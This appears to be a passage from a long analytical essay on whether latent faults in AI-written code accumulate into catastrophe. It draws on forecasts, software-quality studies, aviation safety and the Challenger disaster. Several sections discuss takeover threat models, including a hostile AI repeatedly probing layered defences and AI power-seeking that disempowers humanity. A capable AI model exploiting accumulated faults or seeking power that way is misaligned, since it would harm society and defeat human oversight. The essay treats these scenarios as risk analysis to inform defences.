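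Other forecasters drew similar conclusions from the METR report. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described how automated systems might all fail together, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

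On these timelines, the faults left by a year or two of unreviewed AI work look minor. A misaligned superintelligence would itself cause the catastrophe, and an aligned one could presumably search the world's software for faults and repair them.

Forecasters do revise their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote their November post in a hurry and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had gone wrong. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical. But both revisions brought the dates closer, and the different methods in the November post give dates within about a year and a half of each other. An argument about accumulation now looks hard to defend if it assumes that AI will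 stay roughly as it is until 2040.

Accumulation might not need that long, though, because faults depend on how much work is done rather than how much time passes. If AI multiplies the amount of unreviewed work tenfold and the fault rate stays the same, one year adds as many faults as ten years did before. The forecast of a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 also leaves a 35–65% chance that such AI won't arrive by then.

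The case for a decisive event also depends on AI development not slowing down. Lifland and colleagues themselves urge a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, organisations will probably continue to use something like today's AI for years, leaving time for slow erosion. Vredenburgh argues similarly that if technical limits stop AI from improving before it becomes dangerous on its own, the decisive risk goes away but the accumulating risk remains, because it comes from the widespread use of systems that already exist.

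The best reply to the short-timelines argument is that if a capable and hostile AI does arrive soon, the faults already in place will help it. In the earlier example of four independent layers of defence, a single hazard had a one in 10,000 chance of getting through. Accidents test those layers only when something goes wrong, but a hostile AI can keep trying. With 10,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the number of holes in every layer doubles, it needs only 625 attempts for the same chance.

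Carlsmith expects that if AI systems that plan and seek power arrive, there will already be many others that don't, and thinks these may help manage the risk. They would presumably help less if they were full of latent faults themselves.

An agent could exploit accumulated software faults to cause a catastrophe, which is a good reason to repair software before more capable AI arrives. But if the damage depends on an agent, accumulation is much less of a separate path to catastrophe.

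### Whether the two hypotheses differ in kind

Grey and Segerie divide risks from AI's interaction with society into decisive and accumulative ones, and they class sudden cascades as decisive. Their small-scale example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes, before people intervened and restored stability. But they write that in such failures "the underlying vulnerability builds up beforehand", which is very close to what Kasirzadeh means by accumulation. By their classification, a rapid collapse would count as decisive even if hidden faults had been building up for years. They cite Kasirzadeh for the two terms, but they classify risks mainly by how fast the collapse happens, while she classifies them by cause.

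Both sides also cite nuclear weapons. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risk to the growth of nuclear arsenals. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as her example of a decisive risk, because a few people have centralised control over the weapons and could start a war intentionally. Both comparisons work, since each new warhead adds to the risk, but a war would cause the harm all at once. Vredenburgh observes that decisive AI risk can build up similarly, with each development decision.

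The decisive view does not always require a single AI system. Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith as one of its representatives, but *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents Carlsmith's argument as requiring only that power-seeking by AI systems grow "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers humanity. Many systems could contribute to this over a long period.

It helps to replace the single distinction with three separate questions, and to ask them of each scenario.

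| Scenario | Does an opponent resist repair? | Do weaknesses build up first? | Is the end sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paperclip maximizer | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh's storm of 2040 | Human attackers might | Yes | Yes |
| A flash crash across many sectors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse from hidden faults | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

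Suddenness is a poor basis for the debate because it separates only gradual disempowerment from the other scenarios. The presence of an opponent is a difference in kind, because it changes which precautions work. Closer review and more varied software would reduce the danger from accidental faults, but an agent that can search for a way around these measures might find one. A recovery plan that works well after an accident may fail against an opponent that has read it.

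The strongest claim for the view that catastrophe needs a decisive event is that people eventually recover from almost anything that isn't trying to stop them. Carlsmith's challenge about noticing, containing and correcting failures assumes something like this. The claim is more about human institutions than about AI, and a society that has recovered from every failure so far could still meet one it cannot repair.

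## The case that societies notice and repair in time

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the way societies adapted to earlier technologies is a fair guide to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large effects will arrive over decades, which leaves institutions time to adapt. They offer this as the median outcome rather than a certainty.

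In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in 2025 that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities grow quickly. Readers sometimes mistake this for a forecast that AI will stop improving. They argued that benefits and harms come from deploying a system, and that many people can step in between its invention and its widespread use. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects.

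### From slow adoption to repair

The argument starts from how cautiously organisations adopt AI for high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because developers struggle to foresee every condition a complex model will meet. For example, a sepsis-detection tool made by the health-records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

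The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this passage. The group thinks the boldest users set the speed of adoption, and it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor counter such figures with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage recklessness.

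Those numbers are old, and they concern doctors who choose to use AI. A hidden fault would more likely get into a hospital through a software update, because hospitals install updates all the time but may take years to approve a diagnostic model. In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project was already citing a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. In the payments case, none of the shops decided to adopt AI; they only updated a library. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect few AI systems to treat patients on their own, but it is weak evidence that the software hospitals run on will have few AI-written faults.

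Whoever causes a failure must also bear some of the loss. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that users harmed by an AI system can put pressure on the company behind it by moving to a competitor or demanding compensation. That pressure is weaker when the harm is hard to detect, and third parties can't switch to a competitor because they aren't customers. When the payments fail, shops lose a day's sales and shoppers blame the shops, while the company that sold the coding agent probably loses nothing.

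Courts could shift some of that cost. But Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software has mostly escaped the liability rules that bind other industries, though this is changing. An article in Lawfare treats lawsuits as secondary to regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which would help most where the victim can tell who caused the damage.

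Once people have traced a failure, engineers and regulators can act on it. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes how US regulators investigated Waymo after its robotaxis passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo found a software problem and issued a recall, though officials in Austin reported more incidents after a software update. The correction was imperfect but began quickly, because bystanders can see a car pass a school bus. The programming mistake behind it was much harder to see. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that automation moves human error from the end of a chain of events to the beginning, where it is latent and far harder to mitigate.

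Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident exposed mistakes in their view. As they would have predicted, the public reaction was fierce although the harm was fairly small. But known control methods would have prevented the breach, and OpenAI had not put adequate protections in place. They now write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The second point is a substantial concession because their original argument placed the danger in deployment. Their remedies include turning known control techniques into usable tools and changing how companies are run so that staff use them.

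### Limiting damage whatever its source

The last part of the argument is that a society can withstand a fault nobody has found. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that governments should invest heavily in resilience. For example, a shop that can take cash, or switch to a second payments library written by different people, can still complete a sale when the first library fails, whatever the cause.

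They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, and they estimate that it delays the wide availability of similar capabilities by only a few months. Resilience spreads the defences across society. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes the original essay's range of measures, from protecting democratic institutions to building the technical and policy skills that any defence would need.

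Their precedent is computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Engineers also built fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. For years, these tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

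The precedent is encouraging, but during the transition 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have weak defences. A fuzzer would also probably miss the shortened timeout, because the library does what its code specifies.

### Commercial aviation

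Commercial aviation is a strong example of an industry that learned from its failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, or by roughly half every decade.

International rules require the country where an airliner crashes to investigate. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame.

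Pilots also report near misses in confidence, through a system that grew out of a 1974 crash. That December, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a national reporting system that removes names, and the aviation regulator agreed not to use the reports to punish honest mistakes.

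It also helps that Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners. A lesson from one crash applies to thousands of nearly identical aircraft, and regulators know who owns each of them and can order a repair.

Even with all this in place, aviation was slow to act on one shared software fault. A flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single bad sensor, and it contributed to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018. The US regulator then estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the program was left unchanged, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. Regulators grounded the fleet within days, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. The learning did work, since two crashes are far better than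 16, but it's uncomfortable that investigators had a good idea of the fault before the second one.

AI deployment has only some of the investigation and reporting that aviation has. US safety investigators look into crashes of driverless cars, but no federal body is required to investigate when AI-written code disrupts a payment system. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a day of failed checkouts would not qualify.

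Reporting is stronger, because software engineers have long published bugs, security flaws and accounts of their own outages. But it doesn't cover near misses well. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it can't include faults that people caught before they made the news.

Faults spread by AI models are harder to repair than faults in airliners, although a few companies make the leading models, much as Boeing and Airbus make most airliners. If a model tends to shorten timeouts, its developer can correct the next version, but this doesn't fix code the old version has already written. That code is also hard to find, because nobody keeps a register of timeouts that AI agents have changed, whereas a regulator can find every 737 MAX.

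The speed of learning also matters, because the number of faults can grow even while the fault rate falls. Halving the risk every decade means cutting it by about 7% a year. If the amount of unreviewed AI work doubled in a year while the fault rate fell by 7%, the number of new faults would still rise by 86% (2 × 0.93 = 1.86). AI might well improve faster than aircraft did, since developers can retrain a model in months, while a new airliner takes years.

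### Failures that are hard to see or trace

A latent fault is harder to notice and explain than a plane crash, which is obvious and leaves flight recorders that usually help investigators find the cause. The fault has no visible effect until something triggers it, and even then people may misread the cause. The engineers in the payments case found the timeout the same day, but they could easily have blamed the size of the sale, bought more capacity and left the timeout alone. A team that does find such a fault has little reason to record whether a person or an AI wrote it, so if ten companies have similar faults, people may never notice the pattern.

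This is the most serious objection to relying on incidents, and Kapoor and Narayanan have a partial answer. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they recommend auditing AI systems before and during use to anticipate catastrophic failures, and monitoring them for unexpected behaviour. The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, which would include paying people to gather evidence before an incident provides it.

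Audits will find some kinds of fault much more easily than others. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will make more mistakes in the work that automated tests cover worst. The shortened timeout, which passed every test, was one such mistake.

The AI Futures Project instead objects that people who wait for solid evidence can run out of time. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators considered a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison is fair to the extent that unreviewed work is growing quickly. But an accidental fault doesn't spread by itself as a virus does, and engineers can start looking for it before they know how dangerous it is.

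Societies have to rely on resilience to deal with the faults that audits miss. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In a later, less optimistic essay, Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risk, and they want serious reform of the institutions that are supposed to provide stability.

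The neglect of resilience has political causes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention. Resilience needs legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act on what they learn. Restricting a few AI companies needs much less coordination and puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

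Like Kasirzadeh, they want many bodies to share the work of defence. She thinks accumulating harm wears down resilience, while they blame governments for never having built enough of it. This difference matters little for hidden faults, because a power company without a tested recovery plan is fragile either way. Jackson (2026) recommends the same policy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, but starts from the gloomier premise that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

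Kapoor and Narayanan argue that societies can notice and repair AI failures in time if they invest in doing so, but they also say that governments have not invested enough.

### Four questions of fact

Supporters of the three views agree on more than their arguments suggest. The AI Futures Project, for instance, grants that control measures like Kapoor and Narayanan's might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did not act as an agent. For accidental faults, their remaining disagreement is about the four conditions for a collapse, which are written here as questions.

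| Question | Harm accumulates | Catastrophe needs a decisive event | Societies repair in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do faults build up faster than people remove them? | Yes | Possibly, but faults alone are not enough | Not where the stakes are high and adoption is slow |
| Do people fail to notice them? | Yes, until a trigger arrives | Rarely for long, if the failures are survivable | No, because small incidents give warning |
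| Do many organisations share the same faults? | Yes, or links between systems spread the damage | It matters less, since a capable agent can attack many different faults at once | Sometimes, so defences should not depend on one barrier |
| Could the resulting failure be irreversible? | Yes, past some threshold | Only if something resists the repair | Unlikely, given enough resilience |

A collapse needs all four conditions, so those who predict one have more to prove than those who expect recovery. Kapoor and Narayanan could be wrong about any of the first three and still be right that societies recover. Aviation and the early internet provide evidence mainly about whether societies notice failures. They can't show whether a failure could be irreversible, because after every crash and every worm the rest of society still worked and could help with the repair.

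## Do faults build up faster than they are removed? Evidence from technical debt

Software engineers call problems that pile up in working code "technical debt". In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on building software for managing cash investments, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing first-draft code to going into debt. The team gets a working product sooner and repays the debt by rewriting the code once it understands the problem better. Until then, the extra time it spends working with code that isn't quite right is the interest. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the team repaid it promptly, but warned that unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. People now use the term more broadly. According to *Managing Technical Debt*, it isn't limited to first versions, and teams take on debt for many reasons, some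 of them good.

Latent faults differ from ordinary technical debt in one respect. Messy code slows developers down, which gives them a reason to clean it up, but the shortened timeout in the payments library slows nobody down. It may cause no harm until something triggers it, and then cause all the damage at once. Measurements of technical debt are therefore only indirect evidence about latent faults. They can show how quickly AI adds code and how much of the known mess people clean up.

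Machine learning created new kinds of technical debt well before AI agents wrote much code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) described several, including entanglement, undeclared consumers and hidden feedback loops. A payment processor's fraud detector could have all of these.

- **Entanglement:** The detector combines hundreds of signals into one score, so when engineers add a signal, the weight of every other signal shifts too.
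- **Undeclared consumers:** The marketing team starts reading the scores from a log to decide who gets a discount. The engineers don't know this, and when they change the scale of the scores, the discounts go to the wrong people.
- **Hidden feedback loops:** When the detector becomes stricter, fraudsters move to a rival processor. The rival's detector learns from the new attacks, becomes stricter too, and drives them back. Each detector now affects the other, although no data passes between them.

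Nobody wrote a faulty line in any of these cases, so a tool that inspects code line by line would probably find nothing wrong.

### A simple model of the stock

In the earlier example of 100 new faults a month, the stock of unfixed faults could grow even though people eventually fixed every fault. A slightly fuller model also covers how long the growth takes and what happens if people become worse at finding faults. Its numbers are invented too, and only the relationships between them matter.

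Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them carry a latent fault, which adds 20 faults a month. If people find and fix 5% of the existing faults each month, the total settles at 400 (20 ÷ 0.05). The table shows what happens if the organisation then triples the number of changes it makes.

| Case | New faults a month | Faults removed each month | Stock after one year | Stock in the long run |
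|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5% of the stock | 400 | 400 |
| Three times as many changes | 60 | 5% of the stock | about 770 | 1,200 |
| Three times as many changes, half the discovery rate | 60 | 2.5% of the stock | about 920 | 2,400 |
| Three times as many changes, limited repair | 60 | 5% of the stock, but never more than 40 | about 770 | grows without limit |

In the case where the stock grows without limit, it grows slowly. Once it passes 800, it rises by 20 a month, and for more than six years it stays below the stock in the case with half the discovery rate. For a debate about the next few years, the discovery rate matters more than whether the stock has a ceiling.

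In the model, faults also build up slowly after output rises. If 5% are removed each month, the stock takes more than 13 months to get halfway to its new level. An organisation that tripled its output would have less than half of the extra faults after a year, so a first year with few problems would be weak reassurance.

To keep the stock at 400 after output triples, the organisation would have to reduce the share of faulty changes from 2% to about 0.7%, or find 15% of the faults each month instead of 5%. AI can also write repairs quickly, but that helps only after someone has found the fault. People who expect accumulation and people who expect timely repair therefore disagree mainly about how quickly an organisation can find existing faults.

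### More changes, with a similar number of faults in each

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each one's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They concluded that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

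The company's total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, close to the tripling in the model, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

Not all of this extra code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It estimated that by the time developers had adopted autonomous coding agents, AI had increased their commits (saved code changes) by 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Faults in unreleased code don't affect users, so the number of faults going into use has probably risen less than the amount of code.

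But each release may contain more changes than before. If all the extra commits went into releases, the same figures imply that each release would contain about twice as many commits as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps on four major app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. When the same amount of use is spread over more apps, each app's faults do less harm, but users also find fewer of them.

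Volume would matter less if AI made far fewer mistakes per change than people do. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best data on this. The researchers, who work at Google, examined 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company over a year in which AI's share of new code rose from 29% to 69%. They then looked more closely at C++, a language programmers often use where speed matters.

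AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones. They also produced about 1.3 times as many findings from sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as misuse of memory. Reviewers raised nearly twice as many objections that the programmer had to resolve before the change was accepted. But the accepted AI-written code had 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety per line than human code, and engineers reverted AI-written changes about 10% less often. The company's checks seem to have caught many of the extra faults. A company with weaker checks might let more of them through.

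An earlier study of open-source projects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), also points to volume as the main change. It compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. After adoption, warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%. The initial gain in speed disappeared after two months.

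Further analysis linked most of the extra warnings to the growth of the code. Cursor had no significant effect on them beyond that growth, but it made code about 9% more complex than growth alone would explain. Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and the AI tools date from 2024 and 2025, so the study is a poor guide to how large companies use today's agents. In the model's terms, though, Cursor increased the 1,000 changes a month and left the 2% roughly unchanged.

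### Why reverts miss latent faults

A steady revert rate does not show that the fault rate is steady. Developers revert a change after they notice a problem and trace it to that change, usually soon after the change goes in. A latent fault doesn't prompt a revert because, by definition, nobody has yet noticed any harm from it.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 changes have obvious faults and 20 have latent ones. Developers revert the 10 with obvious faults, so the revert rate is 1%. If the number with latent faults doubles to 40, the revert rate is still 1%. If developers also check less carefully, they may miss some of the obvious faults, and the revert rate will fall while the code gets worse.

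Repairing the shortened timeout might not have counted as a revert, because the maintainers could have restored the old value in a new change.

Tran and colleagues' data show a problem that revert rates did not reflect. Over the year, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that used by functions written mostly by people, and their memory use grew about 8% more. This extra load built up in working products while engineers were reverting AI-written changes less often than human ones. The load isn't a latent fault, but it uses up spare capacity, and the shortened timeout led to an outage because spare capacity was lacking.

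He and colleagues caution that revert rates and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems, and they treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also checked whether developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change, and found that they were not. Two weeks may be too short to catch a fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as traffic on the busiest shopping day of the year.

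### Counting the faults that remain

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how many faults had accumulated. They collected about 302,600 commits that identified an AI tool as an author, from 6,299 public projects on GitHub. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each commit and found that the AI tools had introduced about 484,000 issues. About 23% of those issues remained in the latest versions of the projects, and the number of surviving issues had grown from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

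Much of that growth follows from the rapid rise in AI use, and the study has no human-written code for comparison. About 89% of the issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to work with but rarely cause a failure. AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

How long the issues last is more informative than how many there are. If people removed 5% of issues each month, at least 85% of those less than three months old would remain, and at most 63% of those more than nine months old. In fact, 21% of the newer issues and 23% of the older ones remained. People seem to remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest for a long time. The comparison is rough, because the older and newer issues come from different projects, and some issues disappear only because someone happened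 to rewrite the code around them. But it suggests that a single discovery rate for all faults is too simple.

To allow for this in the model, suppose that 18 of the 20 new faults each month are easy to find and two are hard to find. Each month, people remove 20% of all the easy faults still in the system but only 0.5% of the hard ones. The number of easy faults settles at 90 and the number of hard faults at 400. Hard faults then make up about four fifths of the faults in the system, although they are only a tenth of the new ones.

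At two new hard faults a month, the total would take more than 11 years to get halfway to 400. This slow buildup gives some support to people who expect timely repair, but it depends on how much work AI does. If AI made ten times as many changes, more than 200 hard faults would build up within a year.

One of the issues that remained when Liu and colleagues checked is similar to the payments case. In December 2024 the AI agent Devin added a web request with no timeout, so the program could wait indefinitely for an answer. An automated checker can find a missing timeout because the rule is simple, but it can't detect that a two-second timeout is too short without information about how busy the server at the other end will get. Liu and colleagues counted only issues that a checker can recognise, so they may have missed the faults that matter most to the accumulation argument.

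Researchers also disagree about whether AI-written code needs more bug fixes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that people and AI agents added to 182 open-source projects over about a year. Later commits changed AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but within six months, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the AI-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones. AI-written code also needed relatively more maintenance in projects that accepted more changes without review, with about 6% more maintenance for each rise of ten percentage points in the share of unreviewed changes.

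Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such findings depend on method. They repeated the analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves. To identify bug fixes, they tried keyword rules and three language models, and compared the results with human labels for 618 commits. The language models agreed with the human labels far better than the keyword rules did. After correcting for the models' mistakes, the researchers found that about 24% of later changes were bug fixes, whether AI or a person had written the original code.

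They also applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, and found that the result about bug fixes depended on how they classified the changes. The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore not yet a secure finding, but this doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose own classifier agreed closely with a person's labels on a sample of 100 commits.

A bug fix also shows only that someone found a fault, so a higher rate of fixes could mean more faults or better discovery. The same problem affects results that favour AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs, and found such changes in a smaller share of AI agents' pull requests than of people's. But if people use AI-written features less, they will find fewer of the bugs in them. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that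 developers modify AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, but did not rule out that few people use the files or that developers find them hard to understand.

Industry reports are weaker evidence. Rahman and colleagues mention reports by GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, which suggest that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. Those reports use totals across millions of changed lines, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes in how people work. Surveys of managers about whether AI-written code has caused an outage are weaker still, because managers may not know whether AI wrote the faulty line and can't report faults that haven't caused trouble yet.

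### Proofs and AI reviewers

AI has clearly increased the number of changes, and none of these studies found a large enough drop in faults per change to offset the increase. The number of latent faults is therefore probably growing, unless AI has also made people much better at finding or preventing them.

Formal verification is the best reason to think that faults could be removed as fast as they build up. Someone states exactly what a program must do, or must never do, then proves mathematically that the program complies. A small piece of software called a proof checker tests every step. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its Claude models had written machine-checked proofs of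 security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

A proof doesn't depend on a reviewer paying attention. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. Verification is also getting faster. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an earlier project in which machine verification was 350 times faster than manual work.

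In the model, a proof can remove every existing fault of a certain kind, and engineers can keep that kind out by rechecking the proof after each change. If proofs prevented two thirds of new latent faults, an organisation could triple its output and still add only 20 of them a month.

But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. One of the proofs from October shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee is valuable but narrow. The payments library could come with a valid proof that it resends a request after two seconds, because the agent wrote it to do exactly that.

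To catch the shortened timeout, engineers would need to prove a property of the library and the processors together, such as that a backlog always clears once a burst of traffic ends. Alvaro and colleagues' mathematical model of retry storms suggests that such a proof is possible for a simple system. It is much harder for a system with hundreds of shops and a dozen processors that belong to different companies.

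Program size also limits formal verification. The blogger astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, considers widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines the lower-risk targets, and recommends other measures alongside verification for larger ones. Small shared libraries are therefore good candidates, and a single fault in one can also reach the most organisations.

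AI reviewers can cover much more code, but that doesn't guarantee that faults will be removed as fast as they build up. At the company with the doubling goal, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The study measured how many changes the automated reviewers looked at but not how many faults they caught. In the model, automated reviewers would have to help raise the discovery rate from 5% to 15% a month to cancel out a tripling of output.

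AI reviewers would also have to make up for a decline in human review. At the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. And an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code.

Better instructions can prevent some faults. In a test on 50 functions, Tran and colleagues gave a coding agent feedback about specific kinds of inefficiency, and the number of warnings fell by 11%. That reduction is far too small to offset a tripling of output.

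### Measuring the hidden stock

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a future study, describes as an open question how AI-written code adds to technical debt from one release to the next. The best way to answer it for latent faults would be to search for them before they cause trouble.

Researchers could take a random sample of changes already in use, some made by AI and some by people, and ask two teams to search it independently for faults. The teams would use every available method, including tests under heavy load, which would expose a fault like the shortened timeout. Researchers could then use the overlap between the results to estimate how many faults both teams had missed. Suppose one team finds 60 faults and the other finds 50, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team has found a third of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about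 a third of all the faults, which puts the total at about 150. Together the teams have found 90, so about 60 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of fault, as they might if they rely on similar AI tools.

Organisations could measure their discovery rate by planting harmless faults in their own code and counting how many their normal checks find. If the checks find 14 out of 100 within three months, the rate is about 5% a month. The planted faults would have to be as hard to find as real ones, including some that appear only under unusual conditions.

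Repeating both measurements every six months would show whether the stock of faults is growing as AI does more of the work. This would be most useful in payment networks, power grids and hospitals, where much of the code is private and outside researchers need permission to study it. If the stock grew there while the discovery rate stayed the same or fell, the first condition for a collapse would be met, but if the stock held steady while output tripled, repair would be keeping up.

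## Do people stop noticing the faults? Evidence from normalization of deviance

Faults can build up because nobody has found them, or because people find signs of trouble, get used to them and stop treating them as trouble. Sociologists call the second process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because earlier departures did no harm. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

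### Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets had several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. On Challenger, one of these seals failed. A presidential commission learned that NASA had kept flying for years despite damage to O-rings. It also learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the night before the launch that it was too cold to fly, and that managers had overruled them. The public concluded that the managers had knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule.

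The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the original records and came to a different conclusion, which she published in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and summarized for firefighters in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997). She found that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, and that the engineers who objected that night had themselves repeatedly recommended flying during the years of O-ring damage.

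The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one. They analysed the problem, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. One manager later told Vaughan that after accepting a first anomaly, "You can't go back." Vaughan considers the first such decision the critical one because it became the precedent for the rest.

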